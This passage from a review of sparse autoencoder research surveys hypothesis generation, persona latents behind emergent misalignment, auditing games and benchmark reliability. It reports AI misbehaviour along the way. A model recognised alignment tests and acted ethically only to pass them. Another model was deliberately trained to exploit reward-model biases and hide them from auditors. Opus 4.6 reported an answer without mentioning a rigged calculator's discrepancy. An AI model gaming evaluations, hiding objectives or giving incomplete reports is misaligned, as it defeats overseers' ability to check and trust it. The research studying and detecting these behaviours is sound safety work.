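The best evidence on that question comes from Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, who compared an SAE method with three others. Their method has three steps:

1. Convert each text to an embedding and train an SAE on the embeddings. About 1,000 latents are enough, because the SAE only has to cover one dataset.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the latents, with a penalty strong enough to leave exactly 20 of them in use.
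3. Have GPT-4o write three descriptions of each of these latents, and keep the one that best predicts when the latent is active.

Each description is a hypothesis about what predicts the outcome. The researchers tried the method on clicks on Upworthy headlines, star ratings in Yelp restaurant reviews, and the speaker's party in US Congress speeches. Upworthy, a website, had randomly shown readers different headlines for the same article.

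To test the hypotheses, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini label held-out texts, then put all 20 hypotheses for a dataset into one regression. A hypothesis counted as a success only if it was statistically significant alongside the other 19. The table shows the number of successes out of 20.

| Method | Headlines | Yelp | Congress | Cost on Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 15 | 15 | 15 | $1.29 |
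| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | $11.02 |

NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and has a language model describe that network's neurons. BERTopic groups texts by topic. HypoGeniC shows a language model labelled examples and asks it for hypotheses.

Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock got more clicks, and those that asked the reader a question got fewer. Some of the findings were new. An earlier study of the speeches identified 300 phrases typical of one party or the other, and counts of those phrases predicted the speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61. Adding 33 hypotheses from the SAE raised the AUC to 0.74, and 28 of them remained significant after controlling for the phrases.

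The comparison with HypoGeniC wasn't quite even, because HypoGeniC used the weaker GPT-4o-mini to propose its hypotheses. HypoGeniC also predicted Yelp ratings slightly better than the SAE method, although some of its hypotheses, such as disappointment with the meal, nearly restated the rating. Language models have improved a lot since early 2025, so simply asking one for hypotheses may work better now. Still, the SAE method had a large lead, with 45 successes to 24, and used far less computation than the two methods that relied more on language models.

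Movva and colleagues also proved a result that explains when the method should work. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts that have some property and texts that don't. If the outcome lies between 0 and 1, then

|S(description) − S(latent)| ≤ (1 − m) / q

Here m is the lower of the description's precision and recall in predicting when the latent is active. The denominator q is the smaller of the share of texts that lack the described concept and the share on which the latent is inactive.

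Suppose 70% of the headlines that activate a latent do well, compared with 48% of the rest, so S(latent) is 0.22. If the latent and the concept each occur in 10% of headlines and m is 0.9, the bound is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. Headlines that fit the description must then do well at least 11 percentage points more often than the others. If m is only 0.7, the bound is 0.33, which is larger than S(latent), so no difference is guaranteed. Accurate descriptions are therefore directly useful for this task, whereas their value for understanding a model was much less clear. The researchers also found in practice that more accurate descriptions led to better predictions.

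The hypotheses are about headlines and are equally useful whether or not any model represents the concepts in them, so this success doesn't show that SAEs find the features a model uses.

Researchers can also apply the approach to text that models write or learn from. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* treats latents as tags on each text and looks for tags that are more common in one model's answers than in another's. It found that Grok 4 stated its assumptions more often than other leading models did. A later version of the work, *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), includes less favourable differences, such as answers containing corrupted characters. Peng and colleagues also describe a study that used SAEs to examine the human ratings developers use to train chatbots. It found that raters often preferred toxic responses, which a developer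 might not have thought to check for.

Two papers extend the method. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes the second step so that researchers can control for other variables when selecting latents. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for patterns typical of AI-written text and uses them to build classifiers that people can inspect.

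### Concepts inside a model

Discovering concepts is more relevant to safety when they explain a model's own behaviour. One such behaviour is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained further on a narrow task starts to behave harmfully in unrelated situations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, identified SAE latents that could produce this effect. Of these, latent 10 was the most effective at steering the original model towards misalignment.

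To work out what the latent meant, the researchers looked at the text that activated it most. In the model's original training data, the latent was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Among jailbreak prompts, it was most active on those that tried to change the assistant's character. They also examined what the model wrote when they artificially activated the latent. They concluded that it represented a type of character rather than a single trait, and called it the "toxic persona" latent.

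*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in four open-weight models. The researchers compared latents before and after training on misaligned data. Latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became more active, while those for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant became less active. Steering with a single latent made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of cases, and could return misaligned models almost to their original behaviour. The researchers also searched a million web documents for likely sources of these latents and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

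This is a good example of an SAE suggesting an explanation that researchers could then test by intervening on the model. They might now be able to control the villainous persona just as well with a direction built from a few prompts, but the SAE helped them discover it.

Attribution graphs trace how a model arrives at an answer by estimating how much each latent contributes to later latents and to the final output. Anthropic's best-known graphs use models related to SAEs that predict a later layer's output from an earlier layer, instead of rebuilding a single activation. Peng and colleagues describe two findings. When researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it", latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the model began the second line. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and interventions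 confirmed it. When the model added 36 and 59, one latent represented the final digit, 5, and another represented a sum of roughly 40 and 50, which together gave 95.

It would have been hard to guess either mechanism beforehand and train a probe for it. The precision of the latents also mattered. If the "rabbit" latent had been active on every animal, its activity would have been much weaker evidence of a planned rhyme.

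Google DeepMind had similar investigations of odd behaviour in mind when it released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025.

### Removing a bias without labels for it

Some tasks involve a known concept but no data that isolates it. For example, a classifier might have to identify people's professions from their biographies when every professor in its training data is a man and every nurse is a woman. The classifier may learn to detect gender instead. The developer may well suspect this, but can't train a probe to tell gender from profession because the two always occur together in the data.

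Marks had earlier studied this problem using Bias in Bios, a dataset of biographies. In his team's method, SHIFT, a person reads descriptions of the latents that the classifier relies on and switches off those related to gender. Marks thought removing the bias without labels was more impressive than discovering it. He wasn't sure that discovering it required interpretability at all. The only other technique he knew of that could work under the same restrictions was a concept bottleneck network, which has to make its predictions through a set of readable concepts.

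However, the simpler method of deleting gendered words doesn't require labels either, just a list of those words. Its success made Marks less confident that SHIFT would work on harder tasks. He still thought the argument for SHIFT was sound, which seems reasonable, since many biases can't be removed by deleting words. For example, no list of words would stop a model from telling users what they already believe. But SHIFT's result on Bias in Bios is only weak evidence that it can handle such cases.

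### Acting on known concepts

Google DeepMind's team illustrated its new approach with a case that was a success for interpretability but not for SAEs. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

Anthropic's researchers responded by building a steering vector from a single pair of prompts. As Nanda described it, they wrote in one prompt that the model was in a test and in the other that it was talking to a real user. They took the difference between the activations on the two prompts and subtracted it while the model ran, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did not beat this method, although they had been developed partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions for concepts.

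This fits the distinction well, because the researchers knew which concept they wanted to suppress and could express it in two prompts. The 8% is harder to interpret. Google DeepMind notes that in experiments like this it is difficult to tell whether the model's reduced awareness of the test or side effects of the intervention changed the behaviour.

SAEs do sometimes outperform other methods on known concepts. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a 2025 project to detect personal information in messages to an AI agent run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. For privacy reasons, the researchers trained their classifiers only on synthetic messages, but the classifiers had to work on real ones in Japanese and English.

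Goodfire ran each message through Llama 3.1 8B and used probes to classify every token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these. Some probes used the model's raw activations, and others used 32,768 SAE latents. The SAE probes found more of the personal information in real messages than the other probes, and their performance dropped less between synthetic and real data. Rakuten put the SAE probes into use, which Goodfire believes was the first time a company had used SAEs to monitor a language model in production.

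In a separate comparison on synthetic data, SAE probes beat raw-activation probes on Japanese and on mixed-language messages, but not on English alone. The comparison used different SAEs for different languages, so language may not be the only reason. Most of the earlier negative results came from English data, so this result may not conflict with them. Goodfire suggests several other reasons why its results differ from the earlier ones, including that it used a smaller SAE and classified individual tokens instead of whole prompts.

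A smaller language model that Goodfire fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE probes at finding the exact boundaries of personal information, and did better when finding at least half of an item was enough. Goodfire argues that probes are still more convenient, because a company can add new ones without retraining a model or running a second one. This argument is reasonable, but it applies equally to probes that don't use SAEs.

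A more surprising result comes from Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*. They wanted to match entries in different formal systems, such as the same theorem written for two proof-checking programs. They averaged the latents' strengths over the tokens of each entry, then multiplied each latent's strength by a weight that depends on its rarity:

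weight = ln(N / (1 + n))

N is the number of entries and n is the number on which the latent is active. A latent gets zero weight if it is active on every entry or if the formula gives a negative number. The method then picks the entry whose weighted latents are most similar. It needs no examples of correct matches.

The table shows some of the results for Gemma 2 9B. The score for each entry is 1 if the correct match is ranked first, ½ if it is second, and so on.

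| Task | Raw activations | SAE, unweighted | SAE, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean 4 to Metamath (proofs) | 0.210 | 0.095 | 0.661 |
| Lean 4 to HOL Light (proofs) | 0.539 | 0.493 | 0.898 |
| Chinese to English terms | 0.650 | 0.404 | 0.754 |
| Programs in seven languages | 0.454 | 0.449 | 0.464 |

The SAE helped only after the researchers reduced the influence of its most common latents. Without this weighting, the latents usually did worse than raw activations. Random directions with the same weighting also did worse than raw activations, so the learned latents mattered too. A language model trained specifically for search still beat the method in eight comparisons, mostly in mathematics. Both this method and SHIFT use the fact that people can adjust individual latents without labelled data, which is harder with the mixed-up numbers in a raw activation.

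### The auditing game

Finding a model's hidden objective is a discovery task that matters for safety. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective, and researchers who didn't know what it was tried to find it.

Researchers first trained the model on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which claimed that reward models, which score a language model's responses during training, shared 52 biases. These ranged from harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, to dangerous, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so. To win, an auditor had to notice the odd behaviours and also discover that the model was exploiting supposed flaws in reward models.

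SAEs helped auditors find the objective, and Google DeepMind later cited this as one of SAEs' successes. But semantic search also worked well, and it only requires searching the training data for passages by meaning, without access to the model's internals. Marks took this to mean that training data was easier to understand than his team had realised, and that fewer tasks needed interpretability.

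A later Anthropic experiment, with AI agents as the auditors, suggests that the SAE had been doing something similar to search. The agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained without the documents about the fictitious study. This is a serious limitation, because in a real audit nobody may know which documents caused the problem, or there may be no specific documents to find.

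### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Anthropic used the same game to test a possible successor to SAEs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the list of latents with ordinary text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbaliser V turns an activation h into a short written explanation, and the reconstructor R turns the explanation back into an activation. Training minimises

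loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

This is the same reconstruction error that SAEs minimise, but the explanation can describe anything that fits into a few hundred words. Both models start as copies of the model being studied. The researchers first train them on summaries written by Claude, because the verbaliser otherwise produces nonsense.

In the audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with the hidden objective. Sonnet could talk to Haiku and, depending on the experiment, use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. Both the NLA and the SAE were trained on generic text that did not include the invented documents.

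Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that agents without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. NLAs also helped agents that could search all of the training data. SAEs did not reliably help in any setting.

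The SAE had latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of bias in reward models. SAEs failed at this discovery task, so the distinction between discovering concepts and acting on them is only a rough guide to where SAEs are useful. An SAE can reveal only the concepts it has latents for, and it may not have one for a rare concept.

The NLA had an advantage here because it began as a copy of the model trained on the documents, so its weights already contained some of the relevant knowledge. An auditor could also start an NLA from a copy of the model, so the comparison is a fair test of usefulness. But it doesn't show that a text explanation extracts more from an activation than an SAE does, since some of the information may have come from the NLA's weights.

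Most NLA audits still failed, and NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours agents found. An NLA trained on a later layer of the model never mentioned reward models. When agents could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, search did well by itself and adding NLAs didn't help. The researchers changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, because they thought the old rules undervalued it. They checked the new rules against 22 reports they had graded by hand.

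The training objective was not a reliable guide to quality. In some early experiments without the initial training on summaries, the explanations degenerated into garbled text even while reconstruction improved. In the final version, better reconstruction did go along with more informative explanations on five tests where the researchers knew what the activation should contain. But the writing got worse during training, and the explanations kept making false claims at about the same rate. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had the worst reconstruction of the three that the team tested, yet it scored best on four of the five tests. (The underlying models also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.)

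Anthropic has also used NLAs to investigate models before release. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA explanations suggested that the model had inferred that the user was really a native speaker of that language. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

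NLAs can invent details, so the researchers check their explanations with other methods, including attribution graphs. In one test, they rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 used the calculator but reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand. An attribution graph supported this, showing that a latent for numbers ending in 91 influenced the answer more than one for numbers ending in 92.

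SAEs also still take much less compute to run than NLAs. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation it explains, so using one on every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think SAEs or linear probes might be practical for monitoring a model throughout its training, which would take far too much compute with NLAs.

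## Tests of the metrics themselves, 2025–2026

People who want an SAE for discovery or monitoring have to choose one from many, and they usually choose by its scores on standard metrics. In late 2025, researchers began to test the metrics themselves. They compared the scores with steering performance and with the scores of SAEs whose parts were random, and they checked the metrics on toy data whose true features they knew. One researcher also had an AI agent push a score as high as it could.

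### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

In October 2025, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* compared the autointerp scores of 90 SAEs with how well the same SAEs steered. The researchers trained five designs (ReLU, Gated, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK) at six levels of L0, from about 50 to 820, on one middle layer each of Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 9B. Each SAE had about 16,000 latents. The researchers scored 1,000 latents per SAE for interpretability, then tested steering on 100 of them with AxBench's procedure.

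They summarised the results with Kendall's tau, which measures how far two rankings agree. Take any two of the SAEs. If the more interpretable one also steers better, the pair agrees, and otherwise it disagrees. Leaving ties aside,

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

Tau is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For the 90 SAEs, tau was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). The more interpretable SAE was also the better one for steering in about 65% of the 4,005 pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

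The link was strongest among very sparse SAEs:

| L0 | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| About 50 | 0.54 |
| About 80 | 0.35 |
| About 160 | 0.18 |
| About 320 | 0.18 |
| About 520 | −0.22 |
| About 820 | −0.05 |

The link also depended on the SAE design. Tau was between 0.32 and 0.42 for four of the designs but −0.20 for Gated SAEs. However, each of these groups contained only 15 to 18 SAEs, and none of the negative values was statistically significant. The evidence that the link weakens as L0 rises is much stronger than the evidence that it reverses.

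The set-up may also have created some of the link between the autointerp and steering scores. The concepts in the steering test came from automatic descriptions of the latents. A wrong description lowers the autointerp score because it predicts the latent's activity badly, and it lowers the steering score because the judge checks for the wrong concept. On the other hand, random noise in either score pulls tau towards zero. The tau of 0.30 is therefore a rough figure, but it is hard to read as more than a modest association.

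Selecting latents by their effect on the model's next-token confidence raised average steering scores from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen, and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma 2 9B. The higher scores come from the best-steering of several subsets tried for each SAE, which probably overstates the method's benefit a little. Interpretability was no longer predictive, with a tau of −0.07 between the autointerp score and the gain from selection (confidence interval −0.20 to 0.07).

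The paper concludes that the link between interpretability and usefulness disappears among the most effective latents, which goes further than its measurement supports. The correlation is between interpretability and each SAE's percentage gain from selection, not its steering score after selection. If selection raises one SAE's score from 0.2 to 0.4 and another's from 0.1 to 0.2, both gain 100%, but the first still steers twice as well. The result shows that more interpretable SAEs don't benefit more from selection, but they might still be better at steering afterwards.

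### SAEs with random parts

Heap and colleagues had shown that SAEs trained on language models with random weights could get good autointerp scores. In February 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* instead randomised parts of the SAE and limited how much training could change them, leaving the language model intact. If a high score shows that an SAE has learned a model's features, these SAEs should score much lower than fully trained ones.

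The researchers trained three handicapped variants:

- With a **frozen decoder**, each latent has a random direction that never changes. The encoder can still learn when to activate it.
- With a **frozen encoder**, each latent responds to a random direction in the activation. Training can adjust only the activation threshold and the decoder.
- With a **soft-frozen decoder**, each latent's direction starts at random and can move, but its cosine similarity with the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.

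They trained these and ordinary SAEs on the same data in the same order, using layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. The table shows averages over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 and 73,728 latents, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Causal editing is measured with SAEBench's RAVEL test.

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
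| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.849 | 0.723 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen version averaged 0.88 on autointerp, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE. Some latents in the handicapped SAEs had quite abstract meanings, such as expressions about future events and deadlines.

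According to the paper's summary, the variants match trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But the probing and editing figures come from different variants, and no single variant in the table did as well as the trained SAE on every metric. In the researchers' significance tests across the layers, models and designs, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-latent probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. With three runs each, the tests could easily have missed smaller differences.

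### What near-equal scores imply

It is tempting to conclude that trained SAEs are hardly better than random ones. There are several reasons not to.

The soft-frozen decoder, which produced the closest results, is much less random than it sounds. Let r be a latent's random starting direction and f a feature's direction at right angles to it. The direction 0.8r + 0.6f has length one and a cosine similarity of 0.8 with r, so the rule allows it. Its similarity with f is 0.6, whereas two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The researchers correctly calculate that a soft-frozen latent has essentially no chance of lining up exactly with a given feature, but it can still partly align with it, far more closely than a random direction typically would. Even when they tightened the limit to 0.95, a latent could reach a similarity of about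 0.31, and scores fell only slightly, to 0.637 for single-latent probing and 0.681 for causal editing.

The frozen decoder has a different problem as a control. Autointerp and sparse probing depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder decides, and this variant's encoder is fully trained. Chanin later tested this by shuffling the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent had another latent's direction. Its autointerp score stayed at 0.790 and its five-latent probing accuracy went from 0.858 to 0.857, but its causal editing score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Sparse probing doesn't depend on the decoder directions, so a good probing score with random directions doesn't show that they are as good as learned ones.

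The problem with the causal-editing score is that an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5. The score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact, which should be about 0 for such an edit, and how often it leaves other facts unchanged, which should be about 1. One frozen-decoder SAE on Llama 3 8B explained none of the variance and its probes did no better than guessing, yet it scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. On that model, the test could hardly have separated good SAEs from useless ones. It could on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where the trained SAE in the table scored 0.22 above the do-nothing level, the frozen-encoder SAE 0.14 and the frozen-decoder SAE 0.05.

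The frozen encoder is therefore the most informative control. It reconstructed activations badly, and only about 30% of its latents had autointerp scores above 0.7, so training the encoder clearly matters. But even with random encoder directions, its best single latents identified concepts with 63.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. That is about 60% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will match almost any concept reasonably well by chance.

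An SAE's score therefore means little until someone subtracts a random version's score. The researchers describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend training all three variants alongside any new design and reporting the difference in scores on each test.

They also noticed that an SAE can reconstruct well after learning very little. After 5% of its training, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, even though most of its decoder directions were still close to their random starting points.

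### Good reconstruction without the right features

The same team tested feature recovery on artificial 100-dimensional activations. They created 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 active at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so a perfect solution was possible. The team counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. The BatchTopK SAE found 3 of them, while the TopK SAE found 99.9%.

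The team then made some features much more common than others, as they probably are in real models. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

This is a severe test. In 100 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.1, so 20 active features of strength 1 produce interference of about √20 × 0.1 ≈ 0.45 on a latent that should be inactive. Real models have far more dimensions, so random directions overlap less. But TopK's success in the easier case shows that the features could be recovered, and explained variance did not indicate which SAEs had recovered them. TopK had no such advantage on language models, where its frozen variants were about as competitive as those of the other designs.

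### A benchmark with known features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more realistic test of this kind. Each artificial activation has 768 numbers and is the sum of, on average, 34 of 16,384 known directions. Features overlap less than in the 100-dimensional test, with interference of about 0.2 by the same calculation.

The features also depend on each other. The team arranged 10,880 of them in 128 trees, where a feature can be active only if the one above it is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Features with the same parent exclude each other, just as an animal can't be both a dog and a bird. Some features are active on up to 40% of samples and others on about one in 2,000, with weak correlations throughout. These conditions cause absorption and related faults.

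SAEs on this benchmark get only 4,096 latents, because an SAE for a language model probably has too few latents as well. Two scores compare them with the truth:

- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different true feature, choosing the pairs to be as similar as possible overall, and averages their cosine similarities. It tests the decoder's directions.
- F1 treats each latent as a detector for the feature it most resembles, and tests whether it is active at the right times.

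Matryoshka SAEs did best on both, with an F1 of about 0.88, despite poor reconstruction. Logistic regression probes trained with the true labels reached 0.974. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso thus reproduced two findings from language models in a setting where they could look for the cause: Matryoshka SAEs give mixed results, and probes outperform SAEs.

They also found the reverse in a Matching Pursuit SAE, which chooses its latents one at a time, always taking the one that best fits what the previous choices left unexplained. It had the best reconstruction of the five designs tested but did poorly on F1 and MCC. When they squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction got even better while its latents matched the true features less well, because it was using accidental overlaps between features.

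The team presents the benchmark as a minimum standard. The artificial data is built to satisfy the assumptions behind SAEs, so a design that fails on it is unlikely to work on a language model. Success is much weaker evidence that a design will work on one, because nobody knows how many features a real model has or how they overlap, and some concepts may not be single directions.

Even when the true features are known, the ranking of designs isn't settled. In the frozen-variants study's own runs on this benchmark, TopK recovered features best and Matryoshka worst. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between each true feature and its closest latent was 0.644 for TopK and 0.309 for Matryoshka. The study used a different recovery score and its own training settings, and Matryoshka SAEs are prone to dead latents at low L0, so the disagreement may be due more to training than to design.

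Other researchers have since used the benchmark. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (October 2026) used it to measure feature recovery, but switched off one of the dependencies between features and, in one experiment, used enough latents for every feature to have its own. Its scores therefore aren't directly comparable with the original ones.

### An audit of SAEBench

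In May 2026, Chanin, who had also helped build SAEBench, used the artificial data to audit six of its tests. One of them, added to the suite later, is a version of sparse probing that uses the 113 datasets collected by Kantamneni and colleagues instead of the original five.

One researcher judged the metrics by three criteria. First, a metric should give the same SAE the same score every time. Second, the score should rise as an SAE trains, and should differ more between SAEs than between repeated runs on the same SAE. Third, the metric should agree with the correct answer where that is known.

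#### Repeat noise

Each test was first run five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with only the random seed changed, so any difference between the five scores is noise from the test. SCR (spurious correlation removal) and TPP (targeted probe perturbation) both delete latents, so their results depend on how many are deleted.

| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
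|---|---|---|---|
| 113-dataset probing, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Original sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents deleted | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column answers a practical question: if someone tests two SAEs once each, how far apart must the scores be before the difference is unlikely to be noise? If s is the standard deviation of one score, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of s√2. For 95% confidence, and with s estimated from only five runs, this has to be multiplied by 2.78:

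minimum reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

Suppose an existing SAE scores 0.174 on SCR with 10 latents deleted, and a new one scores 0.200, which is 15% higher. Since s is 0.008, the minimum reliable difference is 3.93 × 0.008 ≈ 0.031, so the gap of 0.026 is too small to be reliable. If the researcher ran the test five times on each SAE and compared the averages, the minimum would fall to about 0.012, and the same gap would be reliable.

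Even a real difference in score between two SAEs may apply only to that pair. Retraining either one from new starting weights could change its score, so showing that one design is better also takes several training runs.

The thresholds come from a single SAE, and Chanin found that the noise varied by up to a factor of two between SAEs. The thresholds are still useful as a rule of thumb for judging earlier results. In Sarawatula and Klindt's whitening experiment, for example, TopK's single-latent probing accuracy rose by 0.055, which is above the 0.035 threshold. In Ghosh and colleagues' ReLU example, cutting the training data a hundredfold lowered the autointerp score by 0.009, which is within the noise.

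#### Behaviour during training

In a second check of the metrics, Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens of Gemma 2 2B activations and scored them at 28 points during training. Most scores rose steadily. TPP and SCR scores fell on all four SAEs at settings that delete 50 or more latents. SCR scores also fell on both BatchTopK SAEs at the usual setting of 10 latents.

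Absorption lowers the training loss, so an SAE can get worse in some respects as it trains, and a falling score doesn't prove that the test is bad. But it would be surprising if more training made SAEs worse at isolating concepts in general while probing accuracy on single latents was rising.

He also divided the spread between the four SAEs' average scores by the typical fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next. At a ratio of 1, picking the best SAE from a single checkpoint is close to guessing. The ratio was about 14 for squared error, 5 to 7 for the 113-dataset probing test, 3 to 4 for the original probing test, and 1.8 for autointerp.

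#### Agreement with known features

For the third lens, he trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, five designs at seven L0 levels each, and built artificial versions of three tests. For example, he used a probe to detect whether feature 1,347 was active, rather than to detect a profession. Autointerp and RAVEL need real language, so he couldn't check them this way.

He then compared each test's ranking of the SAEs with their ranking by MCC, using Spearman's correlation, another measure of agreement that runs from −1 to 1. Sparse probing with 16 latents agreed fairly well with the truth, at 0.49 to 0.87 for concepts that the SAEs had room to represent, at least in part. The deletion tests did much worse:

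| Test | 10 latents deleted | 100 deleted | 500 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP, common features | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, rare features (control) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

The SAEs had too few latents to represent the rare features, so TPP scores on those features should not reflect SAE quality. Yet these scores agreed with MCC better than the scores on common features did, which suggests that TPP measures something other than what its designers intended.

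SCR had a value of 0.65 at the usual setting, but 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher on SCR than an SAE that Chanin had built from the true features, which is as good as an SAE of that size can be. SCR's agreement with MCC also ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across three altered versions of the artificial data, though with only five trained SAEs for each version. On the original data, changing the batch size used to train the test's internal classifier could lower the agreement from 0.79 to 0.54.

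It isn't clear why better SAEs do worse when SCR deletes 500 latents. A good SAE may represent a concept such as gender with only a few latents, so that most of the 500 deletions remove other information the classifier needs. If a poor SAE spreads gender over many latents, deleting hundreds of them would do less unintended harm.

Chanin recommends that people stop using SCR and TPP altogether. The evidence against SCR is strong with many deletions, and the evidence against TPP is strong with few, but the evidence is more mixed elsewhere. TPP agreed reasonably well with MCC on the altered versions of the data, at 0.65 to 0.77, although those comparisons included three deliberately damaged SAEs and the perfect one, which makes agreement easier. Still, a test that works only at some settings and on some data is a poor way to choose between designs.

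This affects the claim that Matryoshka SAEs are better than their rivals, because SCR and TPP supplied some of the main evidence for it. The claim still holds, but it now depends more on absorption and sparse probing, and on the F1 and MCC results from SynthSAEBench.

#### Why 113 datasets did best

The 113-dataset probing test was the most reliable of the six. Chanin attributes this to two design choices. The test averages over many more datasets than the original probing test, which uses five, or SCR and TPP, which use two each, so the result depends less on the quirks of any one dataset. It also uses cross-validation to choose how strongly to regularise each probe, testing several values on held-out parts of the training data. The original test uses a fixed setting.

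Probing can be reliable and still miss differences between SAEs. It ignores the decoder, so the SAE with shuffled decoder directions scored 0.881, exactly the same as the intact one. An SAE with random weights still reached 0.745. On the artificial data, nearly every trained SAE scored more than 99% on single features in the similar test with 16 latents, although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The test may therefore stop distinguishing SAEs well before they are perfect.

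#### Close variants

Most research on SAEs compares versions that differ in one detail. To imitate this, Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE, three times each. The versions differed only in how many nested sizes each training step used. He then worked out how much of the variation in each score came from the version, the training run, and the checkpoint.

| Score | Version | Training run | Checkpoint |
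|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| 113-dataset probing, five latents | 25% | 9% | 66% |
| Autointerp | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Original sparse probing, one latent | 5% | 71% | 24% |

A score counted as reliable if the version accounted for more than 20%, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. Only seven of 34 scores passed. Four were basic measures, such as squared error and the share of latents that were alive. The other three were two versions of the 113-dataset probing test and part of RAVEL.

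The scores also gave conflicting rankings. The average correlation between two tests' rankings was 0.44 when the SAEs were very different, but only 0.08 for the four close variants. Squared error ranked the variants in the same order on all three training runs, with the one with the fewest nested sizes first. The 113-dataset probing test with five latents consistently ranked a different variant first.

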